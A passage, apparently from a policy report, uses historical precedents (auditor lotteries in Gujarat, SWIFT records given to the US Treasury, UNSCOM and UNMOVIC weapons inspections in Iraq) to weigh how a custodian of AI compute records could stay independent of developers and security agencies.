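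No instrument can measure whether a job was capabilities research. The closest equivalent to a back-check would be a second reviewer who classifies the same job without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Paying for accuracy would then mean paying for agreement, and two reviewers who learned the field at the same company might make the same mistake. It would be safer to tie pay for accuracy only to the hours and hardware.

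Bunching just below a limit would also be harder to interpret. If a law capped capabilities research at 15% of compute, a series of reports at 14.8% would be weak evidence of false reporting, because an honest company can control its chip use more precisely than a textile factory can control its waste water.

Back-checking a 20% sample works well for catching an auditor who falsifies many readings. If ten readings are false and the checks are independent, the chance of back-checking at least one of them is about 89%. But a 20% sample would miss a single mislabelled training run four times out of five. Since very large runs are rare, a custodian could back-check all of them and sample the rest.

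### Too few auditors for a lottery

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, with more capacity than the reformed system needed. AI has few companies to audit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that only a small number have the computing power. Few outsiders are qualified to audit them.

Suppose three firms can audit five developers, and a lottery assigns each developer one of the firms every year. Over five years, a developer has an 87% chance of drawing a given firm at least once. It could afford to win favor with all three, for example by paying them for consulting work, whereas a factory in Gujarat would have had to win favor with more than thirty. The threat of striking off a dishonest auditor would also be weaker, because the custodian would lose a third of its auditing capacity.

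Conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of auditors further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it, and recommends public registers of conflicts and limits on selling other services to audited companies. Roles can also overlap. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy's team is the US-approved security consultant for one computing project the paper cites, and helped design the system behind another while working at a different firm. India's 2025 rules would bar auditors from checking their own work, which is sensible but could exclude some of the few people who understand such systems.

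Random assignment is only one way to stop a company from choosing its own auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or paying them from a central fund. A central fund would work even with three auditors, though someone would still have to decide how to finance it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns that it may cause delays and limit the supply of auditors. It adds that auditors may need security clearances to see sensitive evidence. The government would then decide who could serve as an auditor, so a measure meant to prevent capture by AI developers could make capture by security agencies easier.

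Annual lotteries would also waste expertise, since a new auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. A custodian could keep two auditors at each developer for several years and randomly assign each job to one or both of them, without telling either which jobs the other was also checking. This would provide hundreds of random assignments a year instead of five. However, more outsiders would see the developer's research, and an intelligence agency that wanted the files would have two firms to approach.

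## SWIFT payment records and the US Treasury after 2001

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) carries payment messages between banks. A group of European banks founded it in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law. SWIFT holds no accounts. When a customer in Madrid pays a supplier in Toronto, the banks involved send each other instructions over SWIFT's network and settle the payment between themselves.

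The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) reports that SWIFT carried 2.5 billion messages in 2005, 1.6 billion of them for Europe. The EU's data protection authorities issued the opinion together after the press revealed that SWIFT had been giving messages to the US Treasury. The messages name the payer and the payee, and some types include free text. One message reveals little, but with months of them an investigator can see who is funding whom. A government could also see which foreign companies are trading with each other, and in July 2006 the European Parliament warned that the transfers could lead to large-scale economic espionage.

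SWIFT is probably the closest precedent for a compute-data custodian approached by a security agency. It belonged neither to the government that wanted the records nor to any single bank. The main difference is that SWIFT collected records to run a service, whereas a custodian would collect them to check on companies.

### Sixty-four subpoenas

SWIFT stored every message for 124 days at two operations centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, so that banks could settle disputes or recover lost data. At 2005 message volumes, each centre held about 850 million messages at any time.

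After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began serving SWIFT's American centre with administrative subpoenas, which officials can issue without a judge. By mid-2006 SWIFT had received 64 of them, slightly more than one a month, and had complied with them all. The subpoenas demanded messages connected with a list of countries over one to several weeks, without naming individual suspects. These included messages about payments that did not involve the United States.

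SWIFT negotiated how it would comply. It copied the messages into what the negotiators called a "black box", which the US government owned and Treasury investigators searched. SWIFT (2006) defended the arrangement in its reply to the Belgian privacy regulator. A written agreement limited access to data relevant to terrorism investigations, kept the data confidential and let SWIFT monitor the searches in real time.

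The Article 29 Working Party objected that the Treasury was getting the messages first and choosing among them afterwards. It thought SWIFT should have released only specific records, case by case. The black box also weakened the protection customers got from SWIFT's rule of deleting messages after 124 days, because the Treasury might already have copies.

Security agencies have a reason to prefer bulk transfers, since asking for one person's records reveals to the record holder whom they suspect. With a black box, the agency keeps its suspects secret but receives the records of many people who are not suspects. A compute-data custodian would face the same choice between handing over records in bulk and searching its own files for the agency. It should find it easier to insist on searching its own files, since it would have far fewer large customers than SWIFT had messages, but it would need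 some staff whom the agency trusted with suspects' names.

SWIFT maintained that it had no choice but to comply. Its outside lawyers thought a court challenge would probably fail, and SWIFT argued that the Treasury would then have had the data without any of the negotiated restrictions. But the New York Times reported in June 2006 that SWIFT's executives had considered pulling out in 2003 and stayed after senior American officials appealed to them and agreed to tighter controls. The report is hard to reconcile with SWIFT's claim that it had no choice. SWIFT could not lawfully ignore a subpoena, but it could threaten to go to court or move its data, and the threat seems to have given it some bargaining power.

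SWIFT did not tell its customers about the transfers, but in 2002 it told the central banks that jointly oversee it, which belong to a set of wealthy countries called the Group of Ten. The central banks took no action. They considered the matter outside their role because their oversight dealt with financial stability, and many of them thought that their confidentiality agreements with SWIFT prevented them from informing other authorities. As a result, privacy regulators remained unaware of the transfers for about four years after the central banks learned of them. A custodian's charter could prevent this by giving its overseer explicit responsibility for agency access and permission to report it.

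### Who watched the searches

SWIFT employees watched the Treasury's searches as they happened and, according to the New York Times, could block any they considered inappropriate. This was a much stronger safeguard than a yearly audit because the employees could act before the Treasury used the results. They also worked for SWIFT, not the government.

But security rules barred these employees from reporting their findings in detail inside SWIFT, so their managers could be told that all was well but could not judge this for themselves. If an employee had gradually come to accept broader searches, nobody else at SWIFT would have had the information to notice. Emptywheel's *SWIFT: Big Brother with a Booz Assist*, a post on an American national security blog, adds that people who share an office with those they are supposed to scrutinise tend to cooperate with them. This is plausible, but the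 post gives no example of a search that SWIFT's watchers wrongly let through.

The second safeguard was an outside auditor, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which reviewed the records of past searches to verify that they were appropriate. The civil liberties groups ACLU and Privacy International criticized the choice in a memo to the European data protection authorities, *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006).

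Their case began with Booz Allen's finances. The firm had revenue of $3.6 billion in 2005, and a trade magazine's 2006 ranking listed it with $1.59 billion in federal information technology contracts alone. The NSA was a major customer. Between 1997 and 2002 the firm won 13 contracts, worth more than $23 million, on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for finding terrorists by searching large collections of personal data.

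The memo also described Booz Allen's staff, which included about 1,000 former military and intelligence officers, among them former CIA director James Woolsey and former NSA director Mike McConnell. McConnell left in 2007 to become Director of National Intelligence. Another vice president, Richard Wilhelm, had argued in a 2004 speech that companies should share more information with the government to prevent terrorism, and that regulation might be needed to make them do it. An auditor who holds that view may approve a doubtful search even if the prospect of future contracts doesn't influence the decision.

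None of this shows that Booz Allen overlooked an improper search, and the memo does not claim that it did. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a motive does not prove capture. But an auditor has to convince people who cannot see the searches, and Booz Allen had a great deal to lose by offending the government it was auditing. It would have failed the test from the share-price case, in which a plausible conflict of interest was enough to bar an administrator.

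The remedy that worked in Gujarat would not have been enough here, because Booz Allen would still have depended on other government contracts even if a lottery had chosen it and a central fund had paid it. A custodian would therefore need a limit on the share of an auditor's total income that comes from any agency that wants the records.

Eight weeks after the memo, SWIFT replied to the Belgian regulator, calling an external audit of government action on public security "a quite remarkable achievement". It did not name the auditor or address the objection. SWIFT was right that the arrangement was unusual, since intelligence agencies seldom let a private company watch them work. In 2013 SWIFT's former chief executive, Leonard Schrank, and a former Treasury official, Juan Zarate, jointly defended the programme as a possible model for limiting the government's use of mass data. Emptywheel noticed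 that they praised the audit without mentioning who had carried it out.

The Treasury seems never to have directly answered the complaint about Booz Allen. In 2007 it gave the EU written commitments on how it would use the data and agreed to let a European appointee inspect the programme. The European Commission chose Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge, who confirmed that the Treasury was respecting the safeguards, as Finextra's *EU review of US tapping of Swift data confirms privacy safeguards* reports. He was independent of the Treasury, but he had spent much of his career investigating terrorism, so he was well able to judge whether a search was useful and perhaps inclined to think it was.

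### Two Belgian verdicts

The press revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. In September the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) found that SWIFT had made "substantial errors of judgement". The commission accepted that American and European law conflicted and that SWIFT had worked hard to get its guarantees, but said SWIFT should have told the European authorities at the start so that governments could negotiate a solution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*, Belgium's government declined to stop the transfers, and its prime minister called for talks with the United States instead.

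In November the Article 29 Working Party agreed that SWIFT had broken the law, and held the banks partly responsible. Much of the dispute was over whether SWIFT was a "controller", which decides why and how to process data, or a "processor", which only follows its customers' instructions. SWIFT said that it was a processor and that any duty to inform people belonged to the banks. The regulators thought it was a controller, because a processor would not have negotiated secretly with a foreign treasury over its customers' data.

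Each step SWIFT took to restrict the Treasury's access made it look more like a controller with legal duties of its own. Handing over the data without negotiating would have strengthened its argument that it was a processor, but given its customers less protection. A compute-data custodian should not face that incentive, so its founding law should make it responsible for the records from the start.

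In December 2008 the Belgian commission closed the case and concluded that SWIFT complied with Belgian law. SWIFT (2008) welcomed the finding that it had been obliged to obey the subpoenas and had acted prudently. The law firm Hunton's newsletter, *EU Privacy and Ecommerce Alert* (2009), notes how far the commission had moved from its earlier view.

Several things had changed since 2006. SWIFT had complained that the Working Party refused to meet it that year, but the second Belgian procedure gave it a formal right to reply. According to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Beslissing van 9 december 2008* (2008), SWIFT's lawyers inspected the case file and the commissioner in charge held six additional meetings with the company. The commission also gave weight to facts it had not considered before, including the UN Security Council resolutions on terrorist financing that the subpoenas cited.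 SWIFT had also begun to change its practices. It joined Safe Harbour, a scheme under which American organisations promised to protect European data, although it had told the commission in 2006 that the scheme was not open to it.

The other changes are enough to explain the regulator's reversal, though its six extra meetings with SWIFT, the company under investigation, might raise a suspicion that SWIFT had won it over. The second verdict leaves the legality of SWIFT's conduct before 2006 less clear than either side claimed at the time.

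### Moving the messages to Europe

The Working Party argued that SWIFT had foreseeably exposed itself to American subpoenas by keeping a copy of everything in the United States. SWIFT replied that a network so important to the world's banks needed centres on different continents, and that its central bank overseers had proposed this. It compared the arrangement to European central banks keeping gold in the United States. The Working Party answered that SWIFT could have put the second centre in a country such as Canada or Argentina, whose privacy laws the EU considered adequate.

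SWIFT later adopted a version of this idea. A timeline on the blog Surveillant Identity (2014) dates the plan for a new centre in Switzerland, with a separate European storage zone, to October 2007. From the start of 2010, SWIFT stored messages between European banks only in Europe, so a subpoena to its American branch could no longer reach them. Records of payments between Europe and the United States were still stored in both places.

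Moving the data meant that the Treasury had to negotiate with the EU, whose parliament could refuse, instead of with SWIFT, which could not. The EU soon agreed to resume the transfers, and the conditions it obtained were the main benefit of the move.

The same protection would be weaker for compute records. A custodian in Switzerland might hold copies of American companies' logs, but the companies would keep the originals, and American authorities could easily order them to hand those over. SWIFT's customers were in a similar position, and SWIFT told the Belgian commission that banks might receive thousands or even tens of thousands of subpoenas a year. Cloud storage is another weakness, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. A Swiss custodian that rented storage from Amazon would therefore gain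 very little protection from its location, unless it alone held the encryption keys.

### Europol checks the requests

The European Parliament rejected a first, interim agreement with the United States in February 2010. It accepted a revised one on 8 July, which took effect on 1 August. Under the revised agreement:

1. The Treasury asks SWIFT for certain categories of messages and sends a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency. The request must explain why the data are necessary and be as narrow as possible.
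2. Europol checks whether the request meets these conditions. SWIFT sends the data only after Europol approves.
3. Treasury analysts may search the data only if they already have a reason to connect the target with terrorism. Independent overseers, one of them an EU appointee, review the searches and can block them.
4. Officials from both sides, together with European data protection experts, periodically review the arrangement and examine a random sample of searches.

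The current arrangement is much better than the one before 2006, because the rules are public and a body outside both SWIFT and the Treasury has to approve each request. But SWIFT still sends the data in bulk, so nearly all of the people whose payment records reach the Treasury are not suspected of anything.

Europol was also a strange choice for the second step. It is a police agency, and the agreement lets it receive leads from the programme and ask the Treasury to run searches, so refusing a Treasury request would reduce its own supply of intelligence. A court or a privacy regulator would not have had this conflict of interest, though it might have known less about terrorism.

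Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, a panel of national data protection authorities, carried out the first inspection in November 2010 and reported serious problems the following March. The Treasury's written requests were nearly identical and too abstract for anyone to verify that they met the agreement's conditions, yet Europol had approved them all. It had relied partly on information that Treasury officials gave certain staff orally, on condition that nobody took notes, so the inspectors could not check that information either.

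Europol and the Treasury then put more of the justification in writing, but the supervisory body still saw a problem that better paperwork could not solve. In a follow-up report quoted in Statewatch's *EU: Joint Supervisory Body of Europol*, it described a "clear tension" between narrowing the requests and the nature of the programme. The Treasury wants a large store of messages because it does not yet know which ones it will need, so a truly narrow request would defeat that purpose. Europol can check whether a request gives reasons, but it cannot easily say how much bulk data is too much. The supervisory body thought legislators would have to decide that.

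Europol's checks had improved by 2019. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2019), which had taken over supervising Europol, spent two days in February examining the six most recent requests and Europol's analysis of each. It concluded that Europol "manages well the verifications", in a passage reproduced in Statewatch's *European Data Protection Supervisor*. Europol's staff now looked beyond the information in each request when judging whether the data were necessary. The six requests were made over six months, about one a month, which is much the same rate as under the original subpoenas.

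The joint reviews have been consistently favourable, but the reviewers have not always checked thoroughly. For a review in 2012, the European Commission (2012) questioned the overseers and a full-time auditor whom SWIFT employed, but its team did not itself check the computer systems or their logs. For the sixth review, ten years later, the reviewers examined a random sample of requests and searches, and the Commission was "overall satisfied" with the safeguards.

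That review also credited the programme with more than 58,000 investigative leads between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. Some of these leads helped European countries investigate attacks. But outsiders can't judge from this figure whether the transfers are proportionate, because the Treasury keeps secret how many messages it receives and a lead can be anything from a bank account number to the name of an accomplice.

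The agreement renews automatically each year unless one side gives notice, and neither appears to have done so by late 2026. The sixth review covers the period only up to 2021, so it is poor evidence of how carefully anyone checked the requests in 2025 or 2026.

### The allegation of 2013

In September 2013 Brazilian and German media reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden named SWIFT among the NSA's targets. If the NSA was entering the network secretly, it was getting payment data without the agreement's safeguards. In October the European Parliament voted to call for the EU to suspend the agreement, but the vote was not binding.

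The European Commission questioned American officials and closed the matter in November after finding no breach. It relied mainly on their written assurances that the United States had not collected data in violation of the agreement. SWIFT said it had no evidence of unauthorised access. The leaked documents are good evidence that the NSA was interested in SWIFT, but they do not establish what the agency obtained. The Commission's inquiry did not settle this either, because the Commission could not inspect the NSA's systems.

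A custodian could therefore negotiate good terms with one agency while another broke into its computers. Contracts and overseers can't prevent that, so the custodian would also need security good enough to resist an intelligence service. It should not rely on the same government for all of its security advice.

### Obedience at SWIFT, drift at Europol

SWIFT's mandate was its contract with the banks. Its data retrieval policy allowed it to disclose messages as reasonably necessary to comply with a genuine subpoena, and nobody has shown that it gave the Treasury more than the subpoenas demanded. It also negotiated limits that the subpoenas did not contain. Under the four-part test, the transfers themselves were mostly obedience to valid American orders, though the orders were broad.

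SWIFT's silence is harder to excuse. Its policy warned banks that subpoenas were possible, but not that the Treasury was receiving their customers' messages every month. SWIFT's published defence did not rely on any American law forbidding it to speak. The Treasury gained secrecy, and SWIFT avoided a public fight with its customers and European regulators. This resembles the informal cooperation that Michaels described, except that it also involved a subpoena. SWIFT's concealment looks like security drift, even if its handover of data does not. The Belgian verdict of 2008 leaves room for reasonable disagreement about this.

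The evidence of drift is clearer at Europol. In 2010 it was supposed to check each Treasury request against written conditions, but it approved requests that its own supervisors found impossible to verify. The Treasury gained easy access, and Europol kept receiving leads. The drift probably came from a shared interest in catching terrorists, helped by the Treasury's condition that nobody take notes. It does not amount to capture, because the inspectors found the problem within a year and Europol was doing the checks properly by 2019. The inspectors had the right to read the Treasury's requests and, unlike Europol, received no leads from the programme.

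## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and their ties to national intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missiles that could fly 150 kilometres or more. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's declarations about its chemical, biological and missile programmes and to oversee their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. As leverage, the Council barred other countries from buying Iraqi oil.

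The US Treasury had approached SWIFT from outside, with subpoenas, but UNSCOM had intelligence officers on its own inspection teams because it borrowed many of its experts from governments.

### Borrowed information and borrowed staff

Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA for most of the 1990s and later led UNSCOM's successor, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the disarmament was supposed to be quick. But Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, and it had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without inviting the inspectors to watch. UNSCOM compared the quantities Iraq had once owned with those it had used or destroyed. When the figures didn't match, nobody could tell whether the cause was bad bookkeeping or hidden weapons.

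The inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq, but they needed to know where to look, and UNSCOM had no satellites or spy planes. The Council therefore planned from the start for governments to give UNSCOM intelligence. The United States and France, for example, supplied aerial photographs.

Governments also supplied inspectors. The Boston Globe reported in 2002, in a passage quoted by the media-watch group FAIR, that some had stayed on their home countries' payrolls. Such secondments save the receiving organization money, but the person's career still depends on the employer who lent them. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that UNSCOM tried to deal with this by making inspectors sign a contract never to tell their governments what they found.

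The contract offered little protection. Teams travelled through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed on the way in and debriefed on the way out. In January 1999 a senior US official told reporters that Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but added that they were debriefed "afterwards, of course". Blix said that some inspectors came from intelligence services and worked for both at once, though he did not know how often this happened.

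### From tips to eavesdropping

The eavesdropping was originally UNSCOM's idea. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners that inspectors could carry into Iraq. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, approved the missions in 1996, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraqi officials warned weapons sites that a team was coming. But the forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information about weapons would also learn about his security.

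In 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automated monitors that sent their recordings to the NSA by satellite. In March 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had been running a separate operation without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1996 UNSCOM had begun sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. Gellman wrote that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept military communications.

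| | Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Automated monitors, from 1998 | Hidden antennas, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Hussein's security forces | Hussein's security forces | The regular Iraqi military |
| Who ran the equipment | UNSCOM inspectors | The United States | US operatives lent to UNSCOM |
| Who decoded the results | Britain, Israel and the United States | The NSA | The United States |
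| Who at UNSCOM reportedly knew | Ekeus and the inspectors involved | The chairman, his deputy and Ritter | The deputy chairman |
| What UNSCOM received | Delayed transcripts, after early complaints that it got nothing | Partial transcripts; Ritter says nothing | Nothing |

### Who controlled the output

Ritter told Lynch that the United States did not run the system at first. He said the Americans pressed Britain and Israel in March 1998 to stop helping, then "bullied their way in and took it over". He said UNSCOM had received no briefings on the results by the time he resigned that August.

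Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus, called it "completely false" that he had handed the operation to the Americans. He said he had accepted help from governments only for disarmament.

US officials agreed that they had taken over, but said they did so to keep inspectors from being caught with scanners. They said they had passed on everything relevant and had cut off only Ritter, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. They also admitted keeping other material, including some that might help destabilise Hussein, though they said it had been of little use.

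Advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, made the most serious accusation. One told Gellman that UNSCOM had "directly facilitated" an American intelligence system in violation of its mandate. The next day Annan's spokesman said Annan had no evidence of any kind for this. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) cites sources who said Annan's team wanted to get rid of Butler, which would have given the advisers a reason to talk to the press.

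All these witnesses had something to protect. The American admission is the most credible because it contradicted the government's earlier denials. It shows that Washington chose what UNSCOM saw and kept the rest. Whether UNSCOM received everything relevant remains disputed, because UNSCOM could not check. US officials once let UNSCOM staff inspect the raw material at the NSA's headquarters, but a single visit could not show what the NSA held back at other times.

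Ritter probably exaggerates how much control UNSCOM had before 1998. In September 1996 Ekeus gave the director of the CIA a memo complaining that UNSCOM had undertaken three missions and been "denied access to the data collected". UNSCOM's inspectors carried the scanners but could not decode the recordings, so other people decided what the inspectors learned. If a compute-data custodian relied on an intelligence agency to analyse its records, the agency would likewise decide what the custodian learned, even if the custodian kept the originals.

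It is also unclear whether the United States used the intercepts to choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. The strikes hit some of the organisations UNSCOM had been studying, but these would have been obvious targets anyway.

### The relays and the recalled colonel

The hidden antennas are less well established than the scanners. Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything strange. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had detected unexplained bursts of radio transmission when American spy planes flew over. US spokesmen also declined to repeat earlier denials that the United States had placed agents on the teams without UNSCOM's consent. The story is probably true, but Iraq's failure to find the antennas is significant evidence against it.

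According to Gellman's sources, American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but thought discovery unlikely. They wanted their own channel because UNSCOM, as a multinational body, might change how it operated. The CIA told Charles Duelfer, the American deputy chairman, about it so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

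UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel named James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who had designed the relays, because the engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work. Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman does not say that the clashes were the reason, but Moore's own government was running the secret operation and could remove him for asking about it. Seeing a colleague recalled for that reason would probably deter most employees on loan from asking similar questions. A custodian that borrows an engineer from an intelligence agency should at least make sure that the agency has not also supplied the engineer's supervisor.

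Under the four-part test, the 1998 takeover looks like security drift. UNSCOM's mandate was disarmament, yet it hosted a system whose output the United States controlled and used partly for its own purposes. The United States gained this control because UNSCOM depended on American equipment and codebreakers. If Butler knowingly approved the arrangement, as Ritter claimed, it comes close to capture, but Butler denied it. The hidden antennas were infiltration, because UNSCOM's leaders had not agreed to give anyone access. Secondment made this easy, since the United States could send spies as technicians UNSCOM had requested.

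### Iraq's use of the spying charge

Iraq, unlike the intelligence agencies, wanted the inspectors to see less. It delayed inspectors, moved material before they arrived and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, declared a growing number of "presidential sites" off-limits. It also accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States and barred its American employees. In October 1998 it stopped cooperating altogether. UNSCOM withdrew before the December bombing and never returned.

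Iraq's objection to American inspectors was partly justified, as the press reports soon showed. It also served Iraq's interests, because Americans supplied much of UNSCOM's technical skill. If UNSCOM had accepted nationality as a reason to exclude inspectors, Iraq could have removed the most capable ones one by one. AI companies could weaken a custodian in a similar way by objecting to every auditor who had worked for a rival or held a security clearance. Some of those objections would be sound, so someone other than the company would have to rule on each one.

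When the eavesdropping became public in January 1999, an Iraqi ambassador said it proved "that Iraq's grievances were justified", as reported in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. Iraq had still lied about its biological programme, and the eavesdropping did not prove UNSCOM's findings wrong. But Russia, China and France already wanted a softer approach, and the scandal made UNSCOM much harder to defend. Intelligence agencies' misuse of the inspectors to get information thus gave Iraq a good argument against inspection, so the two pressures on UNSCOM reinforced each other, as Laffont and Tirole's model allows.

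Blix thought the scandal was one reason the Security Council replaced UNSCOM. Ekeus thought the replacement was a mistake and blamed the British government for ending UNSCOM. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records his comment that UNSCOM was arguably the most successful inspection regime in disarmament history.

### UNMOVIC and the one-way rule

UN Security Council Resolution 1284, adopted in December 1999, created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. UNMOVIC's staff were to come from as many parts of the world as possible and to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government.

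Sales of Iraqi oil funded UNMOVIC, as The Herald notes, so it could afford to employ its own staff. Iraq was paying for its own inspection, much as factories in Gujarat paid for their audits. But the UN controlled the oil money, so Iraq could not punish an unwelcome report by withholding payment.

The resolution also created a College of Commissioners, a panel of experts appointed by the secretary-general after consulting UNMOVIC's chairman and the Council. The College was to give the chairman "advice and guidance", including on major decisions and written reports, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

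Blix became chairman of UNMOVIC in March 2000. He replaced the transit base in Bahrain with one in Cyprus and refused to accept intelligence data until UNMOVIC had its own intelligence expert, as he explained in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. NIST's reviewers later recommended the same practice, having someone on staff who can judge what a more powerful agency offers.

The best-known rule of Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, was that intelligence should flow only from agencies to inspectors. In an interview published by the IAEA Bulletin (2004), he said agencies could tell inspectors where to look but had to understand that there was "no quid pro quo". In practice, he told the Iraq Inquiry, UNMOVIC probably did tell agencies whether their tips had led to anything, though a more rigid chairman would have made them wait for his report to the Security Council.

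The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group, thought a strict rule would be shortsighted because governments that never learn what inspectors found cannot tell which of their sources are unreliable, and may stop offering good tips. The institute argued that controlled sharing in both directions had been critical to many of the best inspections of the 1990s. The argument is sound for questions such as whether a machine is at the site where a government said it would be, and Blix's exception allowed roughly that much sharing.

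A compute-data custodian would need a stricter version of UNMOVIC's one-way rule. Suppose an agency tells it that a developer has an undeclared data centre. The custodian could check and publish the answer in its next regular report, so that the agency learned it when everyone else did. But if the tip is that a particular customer is training a dangerous model, any reply to the agency reveals something from that customer's records. The custodian should then answer only through the legal process set out in its charter. UNMOVIC was also protected by the UN's legal immunity, which prevents national courts from ordering the UN to hand over its files, whereas a private custodian could be subpoenaed even if it had a one-way rule.

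### What UNMOVIC found

Inspections ran from 27 November 2002 until 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. In about 700 inspections, UNMOVIC found no weapons of mass destruction. It did find illegally imported missile engines, empty chemical warheads and a store of nuclear documents. It also ordered Iraq to destroy its Al-Samoud 2 missiles, which had flown about 180 kilometres in a test. Iraq had time to destroy about 70 of them.

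Governments suggested about 100 sites to UNMOVIC, which visited about 30 of them. The IAEA Bulletin lists three finds that came from intelligence: the warheads, the engines and the documents. But Blix told the inquiry that his inspectors had found the warheads unaided, at a site Iraq had declared, which leaves two finds that came from intelligence tips.

UNMOVIC's restraint is good evidence of its independence. In late 2002, Blix privately believed Iraq had banned weapons, as did the governments supplying his tips, but he did not report that the weapons existed. By June 2003, American and British troops had searched more than 230 suspected sites without finding any banned weapons, according to the Associated Press's *Blix Accuses US of Smear Campaign* (2003).

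The case also weakens the objection that a one-way rule leaves governments ignorant. Blix reported that the suggested sites had contained no weapons of mass destruction, which gave London and Washington the feedback they needed. He thought they should have concluded that their sources were poor, but they did not act on the feedback.

Iraq never denied UNMOVIC access to a site, whereas it had often turned UNSCOM away. UNMOVIC's redesign may have helped. Iraq accepted American U-2 spy planes after Blix proposed adding French and Russian aircraft and German drones, which he thought made the flights less humiliating. But the United States was also massing 250,000 troops nearby, and Blix gave them more of the credit for Iraq's cooperation, which might have been much weaker without them.

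UNMOVIC's losses are harder to measure. It had about 100 inspectors in January 2003 and was training a larger pool, so time seems to have limited it more than a lack of experts. It did lose some information. The case that Iraq still had anthrax looked convincing to Blix, but part of it rested on a CIA document that the agency would not show him, so he refused to say that the anthrax existed. A chairman with closer ties to the CIA might have seen the document, but he might also have repeated the claim, which turned out to be unfounded.

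### Pressure, a leaked draft and suspected bugging

UNMOVIC's staff rules did not stop governments from pressuring Blix. American and British officials pushed him to take Iraqi scientists abroad for interviews. Blix thought the scientists would reveal little because they would leave relatives behind, and he suspected the Americans hoped that some would defect. Yet he admitted that UNMOVIC would have been "driven to it in the end". The Council had authorised such interviews, so agreeing would not have broken the mandate, but it could have led the inspectors to help foreign intelligence agencies recruit Iraqi scientists.

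The College of Commissioners was another weakness, because its members could pass UNMOVIC documents to their own governments. In early March 2003 UNMOVIC was finishing a long document on unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons. Before most of the Security Council had seen it, the British member of the College gave it to Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary, and an American member gave it to Colin Powell, the US secretary of state. Straw read it on the plane to a Council meeting and treated it as new evidence of Iraqi obstruction. Blix said that it mostly described the 1990s, and that he was then telling the Council that Iraq was behaving better.

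Blix was not sure whether Straw was entitled to the document. If Straw was, the rules were badly written, because they let commissioners share drafts with their own governments before others saw them. The same could happen at a custodian if a board member nominated by a developer or an agency saw a report early, however carefully the custodian had chosen its staff.

Blix also came to suspect that the United States was spying on him, though he had "no hard evidence", according to Dawn's *Blix says he suspects US spied on him* (2004). He said in 2004 that he had asked a UN team to sweep his office and home for bugs, and that he went to restaurants or into the street for sensitive conversations, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix* (2004). Separately, Australian media cited a member of Australia's intelligence service as saying that allied agencies had tapped his phone whenever he was in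 Iraq.

The best evidence is a set of photographs that John Wolf, a US assistant secretary of state, showed Blix shortly before the war. Wolf refused to say where they came from. Blix thought they could only have come from the UN weapons office, according to The Independent's *UN steps up anti-spying measures as Blix reveals belief he was bugged*. In 2010 he said he had assumed there was a mole in Iraq. A mole would suggest that at least one inspector stayed loyal to a government while working for the UN, but a stolen file or a hacked computer could also explain the photographs.

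## The airline-owned ticket clearing house that sold records to US agencies

The Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC), which settles payments between US travel agencies and airlines, sold federal agencies access to passengers' ticket records under ordinary commercial contracts. SWIFT, by contrast, released payment records under subpoena, and intelligence agencies gained access to UNSCOM through the staff and equipment it borrowed.

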